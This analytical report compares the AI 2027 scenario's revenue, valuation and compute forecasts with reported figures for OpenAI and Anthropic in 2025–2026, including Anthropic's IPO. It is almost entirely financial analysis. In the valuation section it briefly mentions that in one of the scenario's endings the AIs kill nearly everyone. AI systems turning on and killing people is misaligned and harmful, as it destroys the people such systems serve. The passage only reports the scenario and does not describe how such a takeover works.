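### OpenAI's 2025

In 2025, OpenAI booked almost three times as much revenue as Anthropic and ended the year with more than twice Anthropic's run rate.

OpenAI's booked revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, between the scenario's two paths, as its year-end run rate was. It was above the lower path's roughly $11 billion and 7% below the $14 billion in Dean's table. At OpenAI's pace, the 7% gap is about three weeks of growth.

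### When the leader passed $55 billion

The lower path reaches a run rate of $55 billion at the end of December 2026. Anthropic passed that level between late May, when it announced a run rate of more than $47 billion, and July, when it crossed $65 billion.

The quarterly accounts narrow down the date. Second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated, and third-quarter revenue to about $68 billion. Because these are quarterly averages, they describe the pace in mid-May and mid-August. With steady growth between those dates, revenue would have passed the scenario's figure of $55 billion a year in late June. Growth was slowing, so the true date was probably a little earlier. The leading company therefore reached that figure about six months earlier than in the scenario.

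Subtracting the partners' fees makes the date somewhat later. To have $55 billion left, Anthropic needed gross revenue of about $60 billion with fees of 8%, or about $66 billion with fees of 17%. It reached $60 billion around the beginning of July and $66 billion around the end of July or early in August. Even the later date was about five months ahead of the scenario.

| Scenario level for 2026 | Due | Anthropic, gross | Early by |
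|---|---|---|---|
| $55B run rate (lower path) | End of December | June | about 6 months |
| $75B run rate (higher path) | End of December | October | over 2 months |
| $35B booked (lower path) | End of December | about 8 October | nearly 3 months |
| $45B booked (higher path) | End of December | about 22 November, at October's pace | over 5 weeks |

The dates for booked revenue are based on the $33.2 billion that Anthropic had booked by 30 September, plus October revenue at an annual run rate of $81 billion, or about $6.75 billion a month. The last date is a projection.

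Steady growth would give a run rate at the end of September 2026 of about $42 billion on the lower path and about $56 billion on the higher one. OpenAI's run rate was almost $50 billion, again between the two, about two months ahead of the lower path and five weeks behind the higher one. OpenAI has not yet been reported above $55 billion on its own accounting, though it needs only another 10% to get there.

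### Slower growth, still above the scenario's

Much of the autumn's coverage was about Anthropic's slowing growth. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. The quarterly increase in dollars also fell, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion, for the first time in the six quarters that the S-1 covers.

But tripling revenue in a year takes growth of only 32% a quarter. Anthropic's bad quarter and OpenAI's growth of nearly 50% were both well above the scenario's pace. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply revenue by 4.7.

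Growth within the quarter was slower than that average suggests. From July to September, Anthropic's run rate rose from about $65 billion to $71 billion, or roughly 9% in two months, while the scenario's tripling requires about 20%. It then rose 14% in October alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. He blamed the slow summer on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in those months.

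Price cuts also slowed revenue growth. Nolan reported Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 5% of second-quarter revenue, so growth would have been about 52% without them. OpenAI had also been cutting its prices aggressively. When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than the use of AI.

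A shortage of chips may also have limited Anthropic's revenue. Tom's Hardware quotes the filing as describing a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than Anthropic can supply. If so, its revenue depended partly on when new datacenters opened, and the slow summer is weaker evidence that demand was fading.

### Booked revenue for 2026

Neither company has finished the year, but results for three quarters are known and the range for the fourth is limited. The estimates here are calculations, not official forecasts.

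Anthropic had booked $33.2 billion by the end of September. If its run rate stays at October's $81 billion, the fourth quarter would bring in about $20 billion. If the run rate climbs steadily to $100 billion in December, as Reuters' sources have said it is set to do, the quarter would bring in nearly $23 billion. The year's total would be between $53 billion and $56 billion.

OpenAI's revenue for the first three quarters adds up to $22.4 billion. The fourth quarter would add $12.5 billion if the run rate stayed at $50 billion, or just under $16 billion if it climbed steadily to $70 billion in December, as FutureSearch says management expects. The total for the year would then be between $35 billion and $38 billion.

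| Revenue booked in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Scenario, lower path | $35B |
| Scenario, higher path (Dean's table) | $45B |
| OpenAI, estimated | $35B–$38B |
| Anthropic, estimated, gross | $53B–$56B |
| Anthropic, estimated, net of partner fees | $45B–$52B |

OpenAI should at least roughly match the lower path. Anthropic's revenue, as the company reports it, should beat both paths and exceed the higher figure, Dean's $45 billion, by a fifth. At the pessimistic end of the net estimate, Anthropic would match that figure almost exactly, so counting revenue as net instead of gross can't make 2026 fall short of the scenario.

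The OpenAI estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests, because two of the three quarterly figures behind it each come from a single press report. Still, an error of $500 million in one quarter would change the total by less than 2%.

### A new leader, and a close second

OpenAI booked more than Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 and much less in the second. Under Dean's rule that OpenBrain stands for whichever company earns the most, the scenario's revenue therefore has to be compared with OpenAI's through 2025 and with Anthropic's for 2026. (Anthropic's revenue is strictly a minimum for 2026, since Dean's rule would also count Google's AI revenue if that were higher.)

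Dean expected the leading company's annual revenue to grow 3.5-fold in 2025 and 3.2-fold in 2026. The actual leader's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025, from OpenAI's $3.7 billion to its $13.07 billion. Anthropic's estimated total for 2026 is 4.1 to 4.3 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, or 3.4 to 3.9 times net of fees, so the slowdown Dean assumed hasn't appeared. The 2026 increase reflects the switch in leader, and neither company is growing at that rate. OpenAI's revenue is on course to grow a little under threefold in 2026, and Anthropic's about twelvefold.

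Dean's extrapolation was a good forecast for OpenAI, the company whose data he used. OpenAI's growth slowed from 3.5-fold to slightly less than he had assumed, and its revenue has stayed near the lower path for two years. The scenario was too low for 2026 because Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Dean could hardly have avoided this by looking at Anthropic's figures in early 2025, since he would have had to predict that its run rate would grow from $1 billion to $81 billion in 22 months.

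Much of Anthropic's rise came from coding. The Wall Street Journal credits Claude's coding tool for part of its lead over OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). By February 2026 that tool, Claude Code, had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total. The number of customers that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Revenue over the previous twelve months had grown roughly thirteenfold, so about two-thirds of it would come from those older customers if the retention figure covers all of them. This helps explain why the slow sales cycles that Randaly expected didn't hold revenue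 back, since existing customers can increase their spending without another long negotiation.

OpenAI has more individual customers than Anthropic, with about 100 million people paying for ChatGPT, but businesses seem to be driving its recent growth. Axios's sources said OpenAI's enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. The same sources gave a $70 billion total that was wrong by OpenAI's own accounting, so their claim about enterprise sales also deserves some caution.

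In AI 2027, a single company leads, with rivals three to nine months behind in capability. The actual gap in revenue between first and second is similar. Anthropic passed a run rate of $50 billion around the beginning of June, and OpenAI had almost reached that level in September, three to four months later. Anthropic earned 70% more than OpenAI in the third quarter, although Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had lost ground to the competition that quarter. For a few months, the company with the best AI may already not have been the one earning the most, a split Dean had warned about.

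Two companies are near or above the path, so the market as a whole grew faster than its leader did. In AI 2027, AI companies' revenues triple over 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew 4.3-fold, from $4.1 billion in 2024 to $17.7 billion in 2025, and estimates for 2026 put it at $88 billion to $94 billion, about five times the 2025 figure. Their combined run rate in September was about $121 billion before any correction for fees. On the lower path, OpenBrain doesn't reach that level until the second half of 2027. However, OpenBrain could spend all of that revenue on a single research program, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each have to pay for their own.

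## Company valuations in the scenario and in funding rounds

The leading AI company's revenue reached the scenario's end-of-2026 level about six months early. In early December 2026 its valuation was still below the scenario's end-of-year level, though the gap had become small. The AI Futures Project puts OpenBrain's valuation at $300 billion at publication, which was OpenAI's real valuation, $500 billion in June 2025, and $2.5 trillion "by 2026". In spring 2026, replying to readers of the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gave figures of $1 trillion for April 2026 and $3 trillion for December. The $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion figures are compatible if the first describes autumn 2026, since steady growth from April to December would pass $2.5 trillion in early November. For October 2027 the scenario's side panel shows a valuation of $8 trillion and revenue of $191 billion a year.

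A company's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its run rate, which is the price investors pay for each dollar of annualized revenue. The run rates below follow the scenario's lower revenue path, except the last, which is the panel's own figure.

| Date in the scenario | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $300B | about $8B | about 37 |
| June 2025 | $500B | about $10B | about 50 |
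| April 2026 | $1T | about $25B | about 40 |
| End of 2026 | $2.5T–$3T | $55B | 45–55 |
| October 2027 | $8T | $191B | 42 |

OpenBrain's revenue grows more than twentyfold over this period, while its multiple stays at or above OpenAI's level of April 2025. That is unusual, because multiples normally fall as a company grows and has less room left to expand. It makes more sense in a story where the biggest gains are always still ahead. (On the higher revenue path, which ends 2026 at about $75 billion, the multiple would be 33 to 40.)

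### Completed deals and reported talks

The next table leaves out talks that didn't end in a deal. Where nobody reported a run rate for the month of the deal, the table uses an estimate that assumes steady growth between known figures.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | $300B | about $8B | about 37 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183B | about $6B | about 31 |
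| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500B | about $15B | about 33 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380B | $14B | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852B | $25B | 34 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965B | $47B | 21 |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25T | $50B | 25 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic, IPO price | $1.5T | $81B | 19 |

Some of these valuations are better supported than others. Anthropic's $380 billion appears in a ChatGPT-written comment that a reader posted under the AI Futures Project's self-assessment, though the run rate given beside it matches Futurum Group's figure. OpenAI announced the $852 billion valuation. The $1.25 trillion figure comes from unnamed sources, and The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no company statement on it.

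Including the new cash from OpenAI's spring round also raises its multiple, from 29 to 34. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports $110 billion raised in February at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, and $122 billion in March at $852 billion. This was probably one round that grew, since $730 billion plus $122 billion is $852 billion.

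Reported talks have been a poor guide to the final price. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Two investors put the original target at $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), a bdnews24 story. The round valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and the company had raised $15 billion at that valuation when Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relayed a CNBC report later in November. Some investors had expected Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, to value it at about $2 trillion, but the valuation was a quarter lower. The final price can also be higher than reported. In the spring, Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $900 billion valuation, and the May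 round valued it at $965 billion.

In completed deals, the leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than OpenBrain does in the scenario, and $1 trillion about seven months later. The seven-month delay is partly due to chance in the timing of deals, because Anthropic's May round valued it 3.5% below $1 trillion and neither company completed another deal until November.

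Lifland instead used prices from secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell to new investors, usually in small amounts. In spring 2026 he judged valuations to be about on trend, up from the 44% of the scenario's pace that the authors had measured in February, because both companies had traded slightly above $1 trillion. A reader objected that such prices aren't official. This is a reasonable worry, since a price that a few buyers will pay may not hold for a sale of tens of billions of dollars. In this case, the May funding round came close to confirming the secondary-market price.

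### What Anthropic is worth on the stock market

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and began trading on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that underwriters later bought more shares and a separate private placement brought the total to $119.5 billion.

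The IPO price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, including employee stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion on the same basis. They closed the day at just over $97, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, for a valuation of $1.75 trillion.

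CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* then reports a record price of $122.18 on 3 December and a market value of roughly $1.63 trillion. The value two weeks earlier was higher, at $2 trillion, despite a lower share price, because it was based on more shares. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18 billion shares, while CNA's figures imply about 13.3 billion. CNA's count probably leaves out options and restricted shares that employees don't fully own yet.

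Counting options and restricted shares, Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 3 December. This figure is better for comparison with the scenario, whose valuation path starts from a private valuation, because private rounds normally count them too. Without them, the IPO price would value Anthropic at only $1.1 trillion, and the company would seem to have gained just 15% since May.

Anthropic's valuation of $2.2 trillion was 12% below the scenario's $2.5 trillion figure and 26% below its $3 trillion figure. If OpenBrain's valuation grew steadily from April to December, it passed $2.2 trillion around mid-October, so Anthropic, the leading company, was about seven weeks behind the scenario. Anthropic would reach $2.5 trillion at a share price of about $138.

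### How revenue got ahead of valuation

A company's valuation is its revenue run rate times its multiple, so a company can exceed the scenario's revenue and still have a lower valuation if investors pay less for each dollar of revenue. On 3 December, Anthropic's latest reported run rate was $81 billion, 47% above the scenario's $55 billion, but its multiple was 27, about 40% below the scenario's 45. The higher revenue offset most of the lower multiple, leaving Anthropic's valuation below the scenario's.

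Anthropic's revenue had probably grown since October, which would make the true multiple a little lower. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cites a GF Securities analyst who thought the run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December. At that run rate, the multiple would be 25.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's valuation was behind OpenBrain's, but by less than its latest price suggested. That price was from October, while the company's run rate was from December. If OpenAI's value rose steadily from $500 billion in October to $730 billion in February, it was worth about $630 billion at the end of December. OpenBrain would have been worth nearly $800 billion at that point if its value rose steadily from June 2025 to April 2026.

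The multiples also depend on whether revenue is counted gross or net. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a July analysis for the research firm PitchBook, compared OpenAI's multiple of 34.1 with Anthropic's 20.5 and argued that most of the gap arose because OpenAI's revenue was net and Anthropic's was gross. Rolfes cut Anthropic's revenue by 30% to put it on a net basis, which raises its multiple to about 29. Deducting partner fees of roughly 8% to 17% instead raises it to only 22 to 25, which leaves most of the gap. The argument is stronger if OpenAI's revenue is converted to a gross basis, because the investors appear to have raised that revenue by 36%, which would lower OpenAI's multiple to 25.

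None of these corrections brings either company's latest multiple up to the scenario's 45. Anthropic's multiple, net of fees, was between 30 and 33 on 3 December.

### What a lower multiple may reflect

Investors pay a high multiple when they expect revenue to grow quickly, or when they expect the company to keep a large part of it as profit. The size of each effect is easiest to see with an example. Suppose that investors want a return of 15% a year, that the company issues no new shares, and that after three years its multiple settles at the level of an established technology company. The growth in revenue they need is then

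growth over three years = (multiple today ÷ later multiple) × 1.15³

FutureSearch puts Microsoft's multiple at about 12 and Google's at about 6.

| Multiple today | Annual growth needed if it settles at 12 | Annual growth needed if it settles at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 (scenario, end of 2026) | 79% | 125% |
| 27 (Anthropic, 3 December) | 51% | 90% |
| 18.5 (Anthropic, IPO price) | 33% | 67% |

An investor who expects 79% growth a year would pay 45 times revenue for a company they expect to become as profitable as Microsoft, and about 22 times for one they expect to become as profitable as Google. Lower expected profitability alone could therefore explain a multiple half as high as the scenario's, but so could lower expected growth, and it is impossible to tell which from the share price.

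Past growth is easier to rule out as an explanation for the multiples. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled between its February and May rounds, the fastest growth either company has had, while its valuation rose about 2.5-fold. Its multiple therefore fell, evidently because investors didn't expect that pace to last.

Current losses don't explain much either. OpenAI's operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, while Rolfes notes that Anthropic was telling investors to expect its first operating profit in the second. If current margins set the multiple, Anthropic's should have been higher than OpenAI's in the first half of the year, but it was lower even after the correction for fees. One possible reason is that Amazon and Nvidia, which sell the cloud services and chips that AI companies need, put up $80 billion of OpenAI's first $110 billion, and a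 supplier may accept a higher price than an investor who only wants a return. Expected costs could still matter a lot. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, about eleven times its October run rate.

When two companies share a market, each has less revenue and a lower valuation, but the ratio of valuation to revenue (the multiple) needn't change. OpenAI's November price and Anthropic's on 3 December add up to about $3.5 trillion, more than OpenBrain's valuation at the end of 2026, but their combined multiple is only about 26. So if competition is holding multiples down, it's because investors expect it to lower prices and profits, or to make today's revenue less secure. FutureSearch quotes Greg Jensen of the investment firm Bridgewater, who thought OpenAI's price was based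 on a monopoly that doesn't yet exist.

FutureSearch expects OpenAI to be worth $1.48 trillion three months after its IPO if it first releases a model that clearly leads the field, and $1.25 trillion if it doesn't. By this forecast, a technical lead is worth about $230 billion, or 18%, while in the scenario such a lead is worth trillions. FutureSearch's median date for the IPO is 20 October 2027, the month in which OpenBrain is worth $8 trillion in the scenario.

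Market mood also accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 eight days later, which raised its multiple from about 16 to 27. No reported revenue figure changed nearly as much. Analysts new to the stock set target prices from $120 to $300, or roughly $2.2 trillion to $5.4 trillion on the wider share count. A difference of a few points between multiples therefore means little, including the one between OpenAI's 25 in November and Anthropic's 19 at its IPO. The gap between either figure and the scenario's 45 is harder to attribute to mood, because no deal since April 2025 has come close to that multiple.

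The prices do give a rough limit on how many investors expect the scenario's 2027. Suppose buyers at the IPO thought Anthropic would be worth $8 trillion in October 2027 if the scenario came true and $1 trillion if it didn't. Paying $1.5 trillion then implies a probability of about 7%, and paying $2.2 trillion on 3 December implies about 17%. Even if they thought the company would otherwise be worthless, the figures are only 19% and 28%. (Allowing for the return that investors require would raise all four slightly.)

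These probabilities are for Anthropic being in OpenBrain's position, so an investor who expected OpenAI or Google to win could believe in the scenario without paying more for Anthropic's shares. Investors might also doubt that shares would pay out, since the AIs kill nearly everyone in one of the scenario's two endings. But if most buyers had expected the scenario's 2027 with Anthropic in the lead, they would very likely have bid the price above $83 a share, because shares bought at that price would have gained fivefold in eleven months.

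## What the leading company spends on compute

OpenBrain's spending on computing power grows from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, almost as fast as its revenue. Dean derived the spending figures mostly from his forecasts of how many chips the world will make and who will use them.

### Deriving the bill

Dean started by forecasting the world's stock of AI chips, which he expected to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, he expected chips to deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per unit of area and factories to produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which together multiply new supply by about 2.2. He thought advanced packaging (joining the processor to its memory) and high-bandwidth memory would limit production, since AI chips used only a few percent of the most advanced production lines.

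Dean also forecasts that the leading company's share of that stock will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Combined with growth in the stock itself, this means the company's computing power grows about 3.4-fold a year.

Its spending grows more slowly than that because each unit of computing power gets cheaper:

growth in spending = (2.25 × 1.5) ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.4 a year

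Dean writes that the divisor is 1.5, which would give about 2.3, but this looks like a slip. In a note, he expects price-performance to improve about 1.5-fold a year at first but only 1.2-fold in 2027, when competition for chips pushes prices up, and he averages these rates to 1.4.

Dean's supplement starts from a New York Times report that OpenAI anticipated $5.4 billion in computing costs for 2024. It then gives two series for compute spending that don't agree. One is in the financial table, beside the revenue forecast, and the other is in a table of how OpenBrain uses its chips, where the 2027 figure is the sum of four quarters. The last three rows below are calculated.

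| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost, financial table | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Compute cost, usage table | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
| $5.4B growing 2.4-fold a year | $5.4B | $13B | $31B | $75B |
| Cost per H100e in use, financial table | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |
| Cost per H100e in use, usage table | $21,600 | $12,500 | $7,500 | $11,200 |

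Spending in the usage table follows the 2.4-fold rule almost exactly through 2026, then quadruples in 2027. Part of that jump comes from the table's price of computing power, which rises by half that year even though Dean expected it to keep falling slowly. Spending in the financial table grows a little faster than the rule throughout, but its computing prices fall every year, so it fits the rest of his forecast better. The $40 billion on the scenario's dashboard for 2026 also comes from the financial table, and the comparisons below use that table unless they mention the usage table.

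The dashboard in *AI 2027* lists $200 billion of "capital expenditure" for OpenBrain, meaning the cost of owning all the compute it uses, not a year's spending. This is compatible with that $40 billion bill. A bill that totals $40 billion for 2026 and grows 2.5-fold over the year reaches an annual rate of about $61 billion by December, or about 30% of the equipment's cost. If chips last roughly four years, as Dean assumes, their owners would need to charge about that much.

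### What the two companies have spent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The audited statement described by Cape Fear Advisors suggests a similar amount. It shows $34 billion in costs for 2025, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. The comparison is rough, because some payments to Microsoft may have been for other things and OpenAI also rents computing power from other companies.

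The evidence for Anthropic is better. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a post about a draft of the prospectus, gives $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025. The post would be a weak source on its own, but other figures from the filing support its total. Financial Express reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, so they were about $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts fourth-quarter revenue at just under 70 cents per dollar of compute. Revenue that quarter was about $2 billion, so compute cost about $3 billion, which brings the total for the year to $7.3 billion or slightly more.

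Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), $9.9 billion in the third quarter. If fourth-quarter spending matches the third, the total for the year would be about $29 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that about $70 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September. If fourth-quarter spending already ran at that rate, the 2026 total would be about $36 billion.

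| Compute spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, financial table | $16B | $40B |
| Scenario, usage table | $12.5B | $30B |
| OpenAI | about $17B | about $50B (planned) |
| Anthropic | $7.3B | $29B–$36B (estimated) |

OpenAI spent almost exactly as much on compute in 2025 as Dean's financial table gives for OpenBrain. It plans to spend a quarter more in 2026 than the table gives for that year, which would put it about three months ahead at OpenBrain's rate of growth.

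Whether OpenAI will spend $50 billion on compute this year is less certain. Its revenue and operating losses, as reported by FutureSearch, imply total operating costs of about $32 billion for the first half (the first-quarter figure excludes pay in shares). If between half and two-thirds of that went on compute, OpenAI spent $16 billion to $21 billion on compute in the first half and would have to spend $29 billion to $34 billion in the second. That rise is steep but plausible, because a budget that triples every year grows about 1.7-fold every six months. Some of the $50 billion could also be advance payment for capacity that arrives later.

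Anthropic has the highest revenue in 2026, so this section compares its compute spending with OpenBrain's. Anthropic's spending is below the $40 billion in the table, by perhaps one to four months of growth. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads in both revenue and compute, but in 2026 Anthropic earned more than OpenAI while spending less on compute.

The reason seems to be timing more than thrift. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of what it used in 2026 before it knew how fast its revenue would grow. When customers wanted more than it could supply, it bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The Tribune reported that this was the main reason for Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss. If the full $5 billion was spent in that quarter, it made up half of the quarter's compute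 bill.

Dean had expected competition for chips to slow the fall in prices in 2027, but Anthropic was already paying a premium in 2026. Dollar figures therefore probably overstate how much computing power the real companies gained in 2026, so it helps to count chips and electricity too.

### Chips and gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, or 2 to 3 million of around 20 million H100-equivalents. Dean's tables give the leading company, OpenBrain, 9% of 18 million at about the same time, or 1.6 million. OpenAI was therefore between two and six months ahead of OpenBrain. The measures are comparable because Epoch AI counts the compute a developer uses rather than owns, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Dean's shares are also for use.

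Power capacity is a second check, because it is harder to exaggerate than announced investment. OpenAI's finance chief said the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of total compute at the end of 2025. OpenBrain would have had about 1.2 gigawatts at that point, using Dean's figure of 750 watts per H100-equivalent, so OpenAI was again ahead.

The comparison for 2026 depends on which of the scenario's figures is used. The dashboard gives OpenBrain 6 gigawatts. Dean's supplement implies 4.2 gigawatts, based on about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, at 700 watts each. FutureSearch's median forecast for OpenAI is 8.2 gigawatts in December 2027. If OpenAI grew steadily toward that, it would have about 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026, roughly matching the supplement and a third below the dashboard.

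The cost of a gigawatt used over a year suggests that the dashboard's power figure is the outlier. If OpenBrain spends $40 billion while growing from 1.2 to 6 gigawatts, as on the dashboard, that cost is about $13 billion. If it ends the year at 4.2 gigawatts, as in the supplement, the cost is about $17 billion. For OpenAI, planned spending of $50 billion and an interpolated power path give about $18 billion. The calculation is crude, but OpenAI's cost is much closer to the supplement's figure than to the dashboard's.

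Dean puts the leading company at around 10 gigawatts in December 2027, somewhat above FutureSearch's forecast of 8.2 gigawatts for OpenAI, which includes capacity from every provider OpenAI rents from. Several problems could keep OpenAI from reaching that forecast. The planned expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, toward 2 gigawatts has been abandoned, about 40% of the US datacenters planned for 2026 are late, and the wait for a transformer has reached five years in some regions.

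Anthropic's filing contains no power figures, as Tom's Hardware notes. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, cites a conference call in which the chipmaker Broadcom indicated that demand from Anthropic would be 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. These figures cover orders through one supplier and don't show how much power Anthropic uses now.

### Research or customers

The share of OpenBrain's compute budget that goes to serving customers falls throughout the scenario. Most of the drop comes in 2027, when the company holds back its best models and gives its AI researchers a large budget for experiments. Dean calls his breakdown a best guess, not an informed forecast.

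| Share of OpenBrain's compute | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 44% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. Serving free users added up to 5% in 2025 and 7% in 2026, so the share spent on all outside users fell from about 49% to about 34%. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI used The Information's reporting to estimate that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion of compute on serving users and $4.1 billion on research and development, which puts serving at 40% of the total.

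Anthropic began with a much larger share of its compute going to customers than OpenBrain has, but within a year its share had fallen close to OpenBrain's 28%. The scenario predicts a fall, but Anthropic's didn't come from withholding products to save chips for research. Its revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving paying customers only a little more than doubled, so revenue per dollar of that cost rose sixfold in a year, from $1.14 to $6.80. Cheaper chips account for some of that increase, and so does a shortage of capacity, which kept Anthropic from serving customers who might have cost more. By comparison, revenue for each chip that serves customers has to nearly double in 2027 in Dean's tables.

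At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in early 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool and gives no finer split, so the filing doesn't show whether compute is shifting from training runs to experiments or automated researchers, which is the change that matters most to the scenario's plot.

OpenAI hasn't given a comparable split for 2025 or 2026. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. It later found the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Dean had assumed nearly the reverse, giving training runs 40% of all OpenAI's compute in 2024 and research experiments 4%. His categories don't match Epoch AI's exactly, since a trial run can count as either training or an experiment. But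 if Epoch AI is right, a real laboratory was already spending heavily on experiments three years before OpenBrain does. The shift from training runs to experiments that Dean describes for 2027 would then be smaller in practice, because most of that compute would already be going to experiments.

### Does revenue cover the bill?

Dividing revenue by compute cost gives a simple measure of how close a company is to paying for its compute from revenue. For OpenAI in 2026, the table uses the company's planned $50 billion in compute spending and the revenue range estimated earlier.

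| Revenue per dollar of compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, Dean's table | $0.88 | $1.13 | $1.40 |
| Scenario, dashboard | – | $0.88 | – |
| OpenAI | about $0.77 | $0.70–$0.76 | – |
| Anthropic | $0.63 | $1.77 (nine months) | – |

The scenario gives two revenue figures for OpenBrain in 2026. The $45 billion figure is slightly more than its compute costs, and the dashboard's $35 billion is slightly less. OpenAI's revenue per dollar of compute spending is a little below OpenBrain's even with the lower figure. Anthropic's is far above OpenBrain's with the higher figure, and would still be about $1.50 after deducting its cloud partners' fees.

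Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than $1 in early 2026 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It then fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter, when expensive short-term capacity arrived.

A company can earn more than it spends on compute and still lose money, because Dean's table leaves out salaries, sales and partners' fees, which are large for the real companies. Compute was about half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 and a little over half of Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million when its revenue was $2.08 per dollar of compute, and an operating loss of $567 million when it was $1.71, though the loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. A company with a similar cost structure would probably still lose money at the $1.13 that Dean's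 table implies for 2026, and perhaps at the $1.40 for 2027. OpenBrain has to keep raising money for most of the story, which may be one reason its valuation matters so much.

OpenAI's losses are much bigger. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) describes documents from the summer of 2025 in which the company expected to spend about $22 billion that year and make $13 billion in sales. Sales matched the plan, but audited costs were $34 billion and the operating loss was $20.9 billion. The plan probably left out pay in shares, which would make the overrun smaller than it looks. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost another $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion.

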